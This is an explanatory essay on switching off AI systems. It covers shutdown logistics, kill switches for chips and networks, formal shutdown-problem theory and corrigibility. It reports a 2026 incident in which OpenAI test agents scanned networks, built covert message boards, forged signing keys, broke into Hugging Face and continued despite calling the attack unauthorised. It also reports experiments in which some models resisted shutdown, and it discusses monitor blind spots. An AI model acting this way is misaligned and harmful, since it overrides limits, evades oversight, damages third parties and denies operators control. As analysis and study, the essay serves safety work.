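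His most important assumption is that only people alive now count. He states this openly, and in a note above the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he says that deciding which timing is best overall would require considering other important factors. He also mentions that his 2003 paper reached a very different result by counting future generations. On that view, even a very long delay can be right if it lowers the risk of extinction.

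A rough calculation shows that whether delaying superintelligence saves lives overall can depend on whether future people count. About 170,000 people die each day, or 620 million in ten years. Suppose superintelligence would have saved them all, but a ten-year delay lowers the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point. One percent of the 8 billion people now alive is 80 million, so the delay loses far more lives than it saves. But if extinction would also prevent 100 billion future people from living, and they count equally, 1 percent of the total is more than a billion, and the delay saves more lives than it loses. The losses and gains are equal when the total, present and future, is 62 billion people. Anyone who cites the daily deaths as a reason to hurry therefore has to say whether people who don't yet exist matter.

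A defender of delay can't just assert that people not yet born count. Many people doubt that never being born harms anyone, and governments seldom give much weight to distant generations. But a parent who wants her unborn grandchildren to have a world to live in isn't making a philosophical mistake either. Bostrom thinks people's concern for living relatives may roughly cancel out, because the old worry about the young and the young worry about the old. Concern for unborn grandchildren doesn't cancel out in this way, because there is no matching concern for the dead to balance it.

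Age and poverty matter too. An 80-year-old with cancer has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy child might lose 70 years. Bostrom therefore argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would make the best launch date earlier. But the sick and the poor can accept that argument only if they would receive the treatments, and they may also object to someone else taking the gamble for them. Nor does personal interest determine people's opinions. Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician who says he is 58, calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

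Pauses can also go wrong. Bostrom warns that work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military projects, and that pausing too early might make people less willing to accept a later pause. These are reasons to design a pause well, and he says his calculations don't by themselves imply a policy. His preferred plan is also difficult in practice, because developers must finish an extremely capable system and then study it for months without letting it do harm. OpenAI failed to do this with its unreleased research model in July.

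## What switching off an AI system requires

OpenAI did switch off its research model, but it stopped the tests on 20 July 2026, nine days after the attack on Hugging Face had begun. Pulling a plug takes a second, but shutting down an AI system takes longer because people have to notice the problem, decide to act, reach every running copy, keep the system stopped, and do without it while it is off.

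Suppose that each of these five steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that the whole attempt succeeds is then

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59.$$

An organisation that is good at every step would still fail about two times in five. To succeed 90 percent of the time overall, it would have to get each step right about 98 percent of the time.

One weak step can sharply lower the overall chance of success. If people notice the problem only half the time and the other four steps each still work 90 percent of the time, the chance falls from 59 percent to 33. Perfecting those four steps would raise it only to 50 percent, so it helps more to get people noticing the problem 90 percent of the time. If people notice only one problem in ten, the chance is below 7 percent, and improving the other steps cannot raise it above 10.

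These percentages are made up, and the calculation understates the case for the control reply because people who fail can often try again. Two independent attempts, each with a 59 percent chance of success, give an 83 percent chance that at least one works. How much a second attempt helps depends on what the system does in the meantime. It helps a lot if a chatbot is giving out the wrong opening hours, but very little if a program has already deleted a hospital's records and the backups.

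*Can't we just unplug it?* is an essay that grew out of a meeting at the British Foreign Office, where officials asked that question. It lists six properties that make a system hard to switch off:

- Rapidity: the system has large effects before anyone can react.
- Imperceptibility: people fail to see how powerful or harmful it has become.
- Robustness: it has no single part whose failure would stop it.
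- Dependence: other things that people value would break without it.
- Defence: it can resist or deter an attempt to disable it, for instance with cyberattacks or propaganda.
- Expansionism: it copies itself or grows.

Any one of four properties can be enough to prevent people from switching off an AI system. Rapidity and imperceptibility make it harder to notice the problem in time, while robustness and expansionism make it harder to reach every copy.

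An AI system can be hard to switch off even if it does nothing to resist. Software engineers try to remove every single point of failure, and they plan for some of their machines losing power. A service built to survive an accidental power cut in Dublin will also keep running if an official deliberately cuts the power there. This matters less while the owner is in control, because redundancy doesn't stop the owner's own commands from working. A bank may keep its records in three cities and still be able to close an account in all of them at once. Redundancy becomes a serious obstacle when an outsider has to stop the system, or when the owner has lost track of the copies.

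### Knowing when to stop

In his 1960 article, Wiener argued that the power to stop a machine is useless without timely information. He allowed that people may eventually be able to understand anything they build, but a fast machine can finish its task before they do, and their criticism then comes too late. A driver has the same problem if his car hits a wall before he can react to seeing it.

Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia. A patient with the disease may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but he can't stand up because he gets no proper signals about the position of his body. The owner of a fast machine could likewise have a working switch but, in Wiener's words, "not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

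Wiener also used the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water and has nearly drowned by the time his master comes home. He wrote that if the boy had needed to search his master's library for the spell that stops the broom, he might have drowned before he found it. The boy can see that something is wrong, but he has no quick way to stop the broom.

An off switch can also fail when the damage is slow, if nobody is checking the right figures. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory has programmed it for maximum productivity and could shut it down any morning. Nothing in the factory moves too fast for him to follow, but by the time he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier, the unsold bottles have bankrupted him.

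Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine in time, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

An automatic cutoff can act faster than a person, but its designer must know in advance what to measure. A fuse cuts the current long before a householder smells smoke, and its designer needs to know nothing about the toaster, because one measurable quantity, the current, separates safe from dangerous. A factory owner could install a similar cutoff for unsold stock only if he had thought of that problem beforehand. An AI agent can do harm in many ways, and nobody has found a single quantity that reveals all of them.

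On 3 November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike introduced a separate tool that lets a firm terminate an AI agent, prevent it from restarting and cut off its network access, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. The tool helps a firm reach the agent and keep it stopped. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, made the same point as Wiener, that a firm still has to know when to stop the agent.

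### From alarm to shutdown in July 2026

The technical report that OpenAI published on the Hugging Face incident makes it possible to date most of the steps.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects test agents scanning OpenAI's research network. On-call staff advise that stopping the test is not required. |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised software service offline. |
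| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board and regain internet access. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detects unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible and stops the tests. |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly. |

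Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected its data. The alert on 19 July came from what agents were doing to OpenAI, and staff connected it to Hugging Face only after they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. The agents, by contrast, had needed less than 13 hours to get from running code on one of Hugging Face's machines to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

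The mismatch between nine days and 13 hours is the kind Wiener described. The June alert fits his argument less well. It came two weeks before the attack, and OpenAI's staff correctly traced the scanning to agents that were using a software service as a message board. The staff had at least some of the information they needed, but decided to let the test run.

OpenAI's new rule covers both noticing a problem and deciding whether to pause. An automated monitor examines the agents' written reasoning and actions, and is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. For the most severe alerts, it pages them at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

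Under the new rule, the agents stop unless somebody shows that the alarm is false, whereas in June they kept running because nobody had made a convincing case for stopping them. The June alarm was real, so the rule would have required a pause if the monitor had rated the scanning serious enough to page anyone.

If both halves go as planned, the response takes about an hour instead of nine days, but an hour is still a long time for an agent. The script that OpenAI's agents ran on Hugging Face's machines checked for new commands every five seconds, or 720 times an hour.

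OpenAI also claims its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be right, but the company is judging its monitor on an attack it has already studied, and the next one may look different. The monitor also relies partly on the models' written reasoning, which may leave out their real goals. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make the models less likely to conceal their goals.

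Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time, missed 20 every time, and caught the other 12 only some of the time, so its overall detection rate was between 23 and 47 percent. If noticing succeeds that often and each of the other four steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole attempt succeeds between 15 and 31 percent of the time. Ordinary misbehaviour may be much easier to spot than an attack designed as a test.

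A more sensitive monitor would catch more attacks, but it would also raise more false alarms. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents a day, ten of them do something dangerous, and the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Staff would receive about 1,000 false alarms a day and at most ten real ones. Reviewing the false alarms alone, at half an hour each, would take 500 hours a day. Staff would have to pause a lot of harmless work, or they would get used to dismissing alarms quickly.

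Paging people only for severe alerts reduces this burden, but a serious case can look mild at first, as the scanning did in June. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if the people it pages don't respond.

### Where the switch is

Most people who use a powerful AI model use a hosted one, which runs on servers the provider controls and receives their requests over the internet. For these models, the "pull the plug" reply is strong. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, who considers a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" because "you literally unplug a cable." The provider may not need to unplug anything, since it can refuse one customer's requests and keep serving the others.

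An AI agent has more parts to stop than a model on its own. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. The harness may run on a customer's computers while the model runs on the provider's. If the provider cuts off the model, the agent makes no more decisions, but programs it has already started can carry on, and any passwords it has copied still work.

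The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agentic AI on 20 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC wrote that organisations "should always be able to 'pull the plug'" as soon as someone detects or reports an incident. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, explains that pulling the plug may take more than ending the agent's process. An organisation also needs controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the model.

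The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, which would let staff withdraw one agent's permissions without locking out the rest. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential. The NCSC also favours credentials that expire quickly. Access then lapses unless somebody renews it, even if nobody has noticed a problem.

Agents that work through other firms' systems are harder to stop, because no single organisation can shut down everything they use. OpenAI's agents used a storage account at one company, an application hosted by another and a public screenshot service. OpenAI could stop its model, but it couldn't change Hugging Face's passwords or clean its machines. Before two companies can coordinate, they also have to discover that they are dealing with the same incident, which OpenAI and Hugging Face did only on 20 July. The NCSC therefore encourages organisations to make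 their agents' activity easy for outsiders to trace. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and in which working out who was behind the attack also emerged as a key need.

Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has done. Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), discusses an AI assistant that reserved gym classes further ahead than the booking system allowed. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list and could not put that person back. That harm is small, but an agent with access to a company's payments could do something equally irreversible with the company's money.

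Agents can also leave things behind that undo a shutdown. After the alert on 5 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the flaws it knew about. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents had a message board again the day after the tests resumed. They built it by writing messages into folder names. OpenAI had trained these agents while the earlier board existed. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a signing key and forgery code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI then had to disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, delete 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and start rebuilding the affected systems.

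A company can test its switch in advance. Homeland Security News Wire recommends a stand-down drill, in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and stopped all activity. The organisation should also run the drill while the agents are working as a team, since tests of single agents can miss what they do together. With enough drills, the company could replace the invented 90 percent with a measured rate, at least for reaching the agents and keeping them stopped.

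Published model weights have no central switch. Anyone who has downloaded the file can run the model on suitable hardware, and the publisher can't take the file back. Suppose that 1,000 people have copies and that each of them, independently, would delete theirs on request with a probability of 99 percent. The chance that every copy disappears is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about 1 in 23,000. A theft could put a hosted model in the same position. Even without one, an owner can miscount. By 23 July, staff at OpenAI had reported that everything using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version and shut that down too.

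### Switches for chips and networks

A copy of an AI model on a disk does nothing until somebody runs it. Running a large model takes a lot of electricity and many specialised chips. The chips are much harder to copy than a file, so a government that can't find every copy of a model might still be able to control the hardware needed to run it.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that work only while they hold a valid operating licence. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, described a similar idea to Hall. Each chip in a data centre would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. The advantage is that the authorities could stop a dangerous system without having to find it, simply by not sending the message.

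If chip licences last a month, a dangerous system will keep running for about two weeks on average after the authorities decide not to renew its licence. Licences that last a minute would stop it almost at once, but a technical fault at the licensing office would then stop every other user's chips just as quickly. The authorities would also need to know which chips the dangerous system was using, or else refuse a licence to all of them.

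Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but, according to the think tank, would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them. The July incident is a reason to take this seriously, because a digital licence is typically a signed permission, and OpenAI's agents used a stolen signing key to forge permissions that the company's own software accepted. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into every such chip. Chips sold before then would still work without it.

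Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a much worse case, in which a rogue AI has already spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. He examines three things a government could in principle do quickly and alone: disable electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shut down the global internet, or deploy a specialised AI against the rogue one.

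According to 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*, shutting down the internet could mean interfering with the protocols that networks use to exchange information, but there are so many cables and spare routes that this may be practically impossible. Another option is an electromagnetic pulse, like the one the United States produced in 1962 by exploding a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific. A pulse that disabled the computers running a rogue AI would also endanger the electronics in hospitals and water plants, and disabling more copies of the AI would require a wider outage, which might itself be a disaster. A specialised AI built to stop the rogue one would spare the hospitals if it worked, but its makers would need a reliable way to switch it off too.

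Vermeer told Hall that stopping an AI on a global scale would be "an almost impossible thing to do". He also thought that local measures could be enough for the incidents so far.

### When pulling the plug is enough

The July attack supports Vermeer on this. According to OpenAI, the agents placed a command-running script on Hugging Face's machines but did not copy the model there. The model apparently still depended on OpenAI's hardware, so OpenAI could stop it once it decided to. A thief who wanted to run a stolen model of that size would need to own a data centre or rent space in one, and whoever supplied the power or the machines could cut him off.

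The outage was also unusually easy to bear because only a few OpenAI staff used the research model. An outage of a popular product would affect many more people. McEachran (2026) warns in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it.

For some hosted models, the provider's power to cut off its own service is enough protection. If a shop's chatbot starts promising refunds that the shop doesn't offer, a customer will complain, somebody will turn the chatbot off, and the shop will lose some money. The harm is visible, slow and repairable, and the shop can help customers by telephone while the chatbot is off.

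A provider's ability to switch off an AI system offers much less protection when it is an agent that can act in other firms' systems. The provider can prevent further harm, but the worst harm may occur in the hours before anyone raises the alarm. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the agent can reach and how quickly someone will notice a problem. A provider who mentions only the switch has given no evidence about either.

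A publisher cannot keep a promise to pull the plug on a model whose weights it has published, because it cannot shut down the copies other people run. A defender can still argue that a particular model is too weak to do serious harm, or that the few people who could afford to run it are easy to find. Both claims may be true, but somebody has to check them before publication, since nobody can recall the file afterwards.

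## Whether an AI system would resist being switched off

Slow human reactions, missed alarms and stray copies can all make an AI system hard to switch off, and the system's own behaviour might too. Shutdown resistance is behaviour by an AI system that prevents or delays its own shutdown. Some researchers expect capable AI agents to show it without being asked. If they are right, the "pull the plug" reply will get weaker as agents improve, because an agent that is good at getting round obstacles may treat the off switch as one of them.

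### Fetching the coffee

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that staying switched on is likely to be an instrumental goal for AI systems, meaning one they pursue because it helps them reach another goal. Stuart Russell later summarized the point as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, explains that on this view even a robot indifferent between life and death must avoid death if dying would keep it from its goal.

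Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee, and it expects a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it has a 90 percent chance of succeeding. If it can disable the switch without hindering the delivery, doing so raises that chance to 100 percent. The robot can choose to disable the switch by comparing these two numbers, without any fear of death, so Samuel's claim that machines have no will doesn't answer the argument. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) suggests that readers who dislike saying machines "want" things suppose instead that machines act as if they do, as a chess program acts as if it wants to checkmate its opponent.

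The argument needs four premises.

1. The system plans, so it compares courses of action by their likely results.
2. It foresees that someone may switch it off.
3. It cares about outcomes that come after the shutdown.
4. It can resist, and resisting costs less than it gains.
5. So it has a reason to resist.

Any of the four premises can fail. A thermostat, for example, doesn't plan. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero plans well, but Thornley is fairly confident that it doesn't know people can shut it down and couldn't stop them if it did. An agent that aims only to do well in the next second loses nothing if someone switches it off in an hour. The fourth premise also fails if disabling the switch takes the coffee robot so long that the coffee goes cold 15 percent of the time, because the robot then succeeds more often by leaving the switch alone. An AI agent that can read its operators'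 messages and run commands on their computers comes much closer than MuZero to meeting all four premises.

Even then, a system with a reason to resist might not resist. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) writes that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The coffee robot might also have a second goal, obeying its owner. If delivering the coffee is worth 10 to it and disobeying its owner takes away 3, disabling the switch is worth 10 − 3 = 7, which is less than the 9 it gets on average by leaving the switch alone.

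But if the delivery were worth 100, disabling the switch would gain 10, and the penalty would still be only 3. The penalty has to outweigh the gain, as conscience did for some people in Morrow's dumping example but not for others. The coffee argument therefore holds for an agent with a single goal, but how far it applies to real agents depends on what else they have learned to pursue, and how strongly.

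### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a goal that would give a robot a reason to keep its off switch working. In their game, the robot is trying to benefit a particular person but isn't sure what she wants. It has an action in mind, and it can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the act is worth +10 to her and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth

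$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4.$$

The robot gets 0 if it switches itself off. If it waits and the person never makes a mistake, she allows the act when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot does better by leaving her in charge, because it learns from her decision whether the act is good.

Now suppose that she makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the act is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

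$$8(1-e) - 4e = 8 - 12e,$$

which is more than 4 only if $e$ is below one third. If she errs more often than that, the robot serves her better by acting at once, and disabling the switch is one way to do so.

The kind of mistake the overseer makes matters as well as the number. In this example, if she stops every bad act but also stops good ones more than half the time, acting at once is better than waiting, so the robot has a reason to bypass her. If she never stops a good act, waiting is never worse than acting at once, however many bad acts she misses, so the robot has no such reason.

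The robot's confidence matters too. If it thinks the act is 99 percent likely to be good, acting at once is worth 9.7, and waiting for a person who never errs is worth only slightly more, 9.9. If she errs more than about 2 percent of the time, waiting is the worse choice. A robot that is completely certain will leave the decision to her only if it believes that she never errs.

In this model, the robot is willing to be shut down because it is uncertain what people want and trusts their judgement. We wouldn't always want it to be willing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. But a system that rated its operators' judgement no higher than a toddler's would have the same reason to ignore them, even if it had misjudged them.

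Designers can't just make a robot as uncertain as possible, either. A robot with no idea what its owner wants is of little use to her, and the paper found that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the owner's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could find out another way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what she wants, and then decide what to do.

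The biggest assumption is that the robot is trying to benefit her. A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee would learn nothing useful from someone reaching for the switch. Even a robot that was trying to benefit her would do better to act at once if she pressed the switch at random half the time, because waiting would then be worth 2 in the example instead of 8.

### Why acceptance is hard to specify

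Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called a system "corrigible" if it goes along with its makers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. Most of them worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky had criticised. They wanted a system that shuts down when someone presses a button and does not try to prevent or cause the press.

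A fixed reward for shutting down removes an AI system's reasons to interfere with its off button only while the reward equals what the system expects from finishing its work. Suppose it expects 10 units from the work. If shutdown earns it nothing, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutdown earns it 12, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by frightening somebody into pressing it. A reward of exactly 10 removes both reasons, but if the work is later worth 13, the system again gains by preventing the press, and if the work is worth 7, it gains by causing one.

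Stuart Armstrong proposed continually adjusting an agent's reward so that it always expects the same amount whether or not the shutdown button is pressed. Thornley thinks this idea shows some promise, but notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways in which such agents still fail to shut down as people want. One difficulty is that an agent indifferent to the button has no reason to repair it if it breaks. Soares and colleagues also wanted the system to pass its acceptance of shutdown on to any systems it builds. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, accordingly distinguish an agent's decision to obey from whether it and all its subagents have in fact shut down. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the work on corrigibility, reported that no proposal had yet met all the requirements.

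Thornley later proved three theorems that make the difficulty more precise. The first applies to an agent that thinks at least one step ahead, ranks its options consistently, prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, and has no objection to tampering with the button as such. If such an agent prefers the outcome in which someone presses the button to the one in which no one does, or the reverse, it will try to cause or prevent the press accordingly.

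For example, suppose the chance of a press is 10 percent if the agent does nothing, 2 percent if it tries to prevent one, and 60 percent if it tries to cause one. The table shows the average value of each action.

| What the agent does | Staying on worth 10, shutdown worth 4 | Staying on worth 4, shutdown worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| Tries to prevent a press | 9.9 | 4.1 |
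| Tries to cause a press | 6.4 | 7.6 |

Leaving the button alone is never the best choice in either column. An agent with no preference between the two outcomes would still escape the first theorem, and the second theorem concerns how rarely a useful agent can lack a preference. Thornley imagines an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can discover zero to five facts before either an early or a late shutdown, which makes 36 pairs of an early and a late outcome. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer for a given shutdown time. If it is indifferent between three facts with an early shutdown and two with a late one, it must prefer four with an early shutdown to those same two. Each early outcome can therefore be paired with at most one late outcome without the agent preferring either, so it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30, it has a reason to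 care whether the button is pressed.

According to the third theorem, more patient agents will give up more now to avoid being shut down later. Suppose an agent prefers finding four facts today and eight tomorrow to finding five each day, and prefers finding five each day to finding five today and being off tomorrow. It then prefers the first option to the last, so it is willing to give up one fact today to avoid being off tomorrow. This is a problem because people want agents patient enough to do slow preparatory work.

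These results apply only to agents that meet certain conditions, so designers who want an agent to leave its shutdown button alone must make it violate at least one of them. The most natural one to violate is indifference to tampering, and a company could try to train the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that this would give much assurance, because tampering is a complicated idea, engineers are poor at predicting what a trained system will do, and it is hard to see how they could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough.

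### Two proposals and what they cost

Thornley's own proposal is to drop the condition that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. A person choosing between careers in law and music may be unable to rank them, even after the law firm adds £100 to the salary. If she had been indifferent, the extra £100 would have made her prefer law. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains why an agent that accepts shutdown needs a similar gap in its preferences. It should work for better results while it is on, but never give up anything to move between outcomes in which someone presses the button and outcomes in which nobody does. Indifference can't produce both kinds of behaviour.

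The same essay raises the worry that a clever agent might get round its own gaps. It could cause the button to be pressed in some cases and prevent it in others, keeping the overall chance of a press the same while improving its results. Thornley replies in the comments that resisting uses up resources, and that a designer could train the agent never to choose an option that does worse no matter when the shutdown comes. Suppose that leaving the button alone yields one unit of work on the first day and two on the second, while blocking it yields nothing on the first day and the same two on the second. If the shutdown comes at the end of the first day, leaving the button alone yields a total of 1 and blocking it yields 0. If it comes at the end of the second, the totals are 3 and 2. Leaving the button alone does better in both cases, so the agent never blocks it, even though blocking makes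 the later shutdown more likely.

In the version that Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested, an agent has preferences only between outcomes that take the same length of time, and chooses at random between lengths. Their agents learned to do this almost perfectly in simple games where they collected coins on a grid. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such agents give up a lot of reward. If an agent can collect one coin in a short game, or nine by pressing a button that lengthens it, an ordinary agent always presses the button and collects nine. An agent that is neutral about length presses it half the time and averages five, and its loss grows with the number of coins in the longer game.

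Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for not paying his taxes, he will be richer if he doesn't pay. The man overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. An agent that books a train ticket would lose little by being neutral in this way, but one that had to renew its own server contract to finish a year's work could lose a great deal. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one.

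The other proposal does the opposite and makes shutdown the AI system's main goal. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, a paper from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Conitzer compares this to a valve that opens when the pressure in a boiler gets too high. The system runs inside two enclosures. The inner one is deliberately weak, and the outer one is as strong as the designers can make it. Between them is a button that turns the system off. The system's main goal is to press the button, and its second goal is to be helpful if it can't reach the button.

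Designers would build the inner enclosure so that a system with any dangerous ability could open it. If they worried about a system gaining unrestricted access to the web, for example, they could set up a public web page that shuts the system down as soon as it visits, and tell it the address. A system that gained access would go straight there. The advantage is that nobody has to notice the danger or decide what to do about it, the steps that failed at OpenAI in July.

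Conitzer lists four assumptions that must hold for the shutdown button to guarantee safety. Every dangerous set of abilities must include a weaker set that is enough to reach the button. Developers must test a system at that intermediate level before they build a dangerous one. The system must then press the button before doing anything else. Finally, people must stop building stronger systems once it does. He calls these assumptions rather strong. The last is the easiest to doubt, because a company whose product keeps turning itself off has a reason to strengthen the inner enclosure and try again.

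A system that seeks its own shutdown also has drawbacks. It may waste time looking for the button, and *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that an agent which shuts itself down at once is fairly safe but not very useful. It may also work well for years, until people depend on it, and then shut itself down. Soares and colleagues warned that such a system might manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, argue that this problem is not so serious and consider the approach promising. Conitzer treats the approach as one tool to add to other safety measures.

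### From some resistance to catastrophe

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad asks whether any of this shows that people would be unable to stop an AI system before it caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He sets out the argument from experiments in three steps.

1. Some current AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.
2. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably do so too.
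3. Without substantial intervention, some of these will probably resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

He thinks opponents are unlikely to contest the first two. He objects to the third, which he says needs far more evidence than anyone has produced.

The most thorough experiment Thorstad discusses is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time. Thorstad calls these three the most capable of the models. He doesn't find the result surprising, because they had been told to complete the task and nobody had told them that shutdown mattered more.

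The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When they said that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time. When they said that this instruction took priority over any other, its rate fell to 2 percent. In a separate study, researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three leading models how to comply, and resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them.

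Thorstad gives four reasons not to generalise from the thirteen models. The task involved no significant harm, let alone a catastrophe. The evidence comes from one study of one task. The resistance that remained after the instructions were made clearer came mostly from a single model. That resistance could disappear if the instructions were made even clearer.

The third of these reasons depends on which condition one counts. Of the thirteen models, three often resisted without a plain request to comply, and one still did with it. If the most capable models resisted most, that matters to anyone worried about more capable ones. The fourth reason is better, because if an extra sentence cuts resistance from near 90 percent to almost nothing, a confusing instruction is a simpler explanation than a determination to stay on.

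The DeepMind result with the replacement system looks like especially good evidence against a wish to survive, since a system with such a wish should object more when it learns that people plan to wipe it. It is weaker evidence against the coffee argument, because a robot that cares only about the coffee has no reason to resist if a better robot will deliver it.

Thorstad raises a related objection to Thornley's first theorem. The theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down, but a request can change that preference. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when he tells it to. An agent that respects people's wishes may be similarly reluctant to go against a request. It may also take the request as a warning, as the robot does in the off-switch game.

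The effect of the warning can be large. Suppose an agent thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that carrying on will be catastrophic. Suppose also that people make an urgent request to stop in 90 percent of catastrophic cases and 1 percent of harmless ones. After such a request, the agent should raise the probability of catastrophe to

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.083.$$

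If carrying on is worth +10 when it is harmless and −1,000 when it is catastrophic, its expected value falls from about 9 before the request to about −73 after it, so the agent should stop. But this result depends on the −1,000. An agent that gave human deaths no weight would estimate the same probability of catastrophe and carry on.

Thorstad accepts that defenders of the argument could assume this sort of unconcern, but he argues that they have to state the assumption and defend it. He considers it much stronger than the claim that AI systems won't always do what people want. He illustrates the difference with his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him.

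He makes a similar complaint about a theorem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023). The theorem concerns an agent that can shut down or carry on in a situation unlike any in its training. Any set of rewards that favours shutting down can be turned into one that favours carrying on, by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to. If the agent was equally likely to have learned either set, the chance that it prefers to shut down is at most one half. With nine such states, it is at most one in ten.

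Thorstad rejects the assumption that the two are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal goats and garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake merely because she has never seen one. Language models also apply what they have learned to new situations, though imperfectly. This objection to the theorem seems sound, but current training may still give models too little experience of shutdown requests, a practical worry that Thorstad grants is worth taking seriously.

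Thorstad has some evidence that models grasp more than the simple agents in these arguments do. Russell once imagined a machine that cures cancer as fast as possible by giving everybody tumours to experiment on. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad reports putting this plan to GPT-4o, after telling it to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to a question is limited evidence of what it will do during a task. In July, some of OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, but went on with it.

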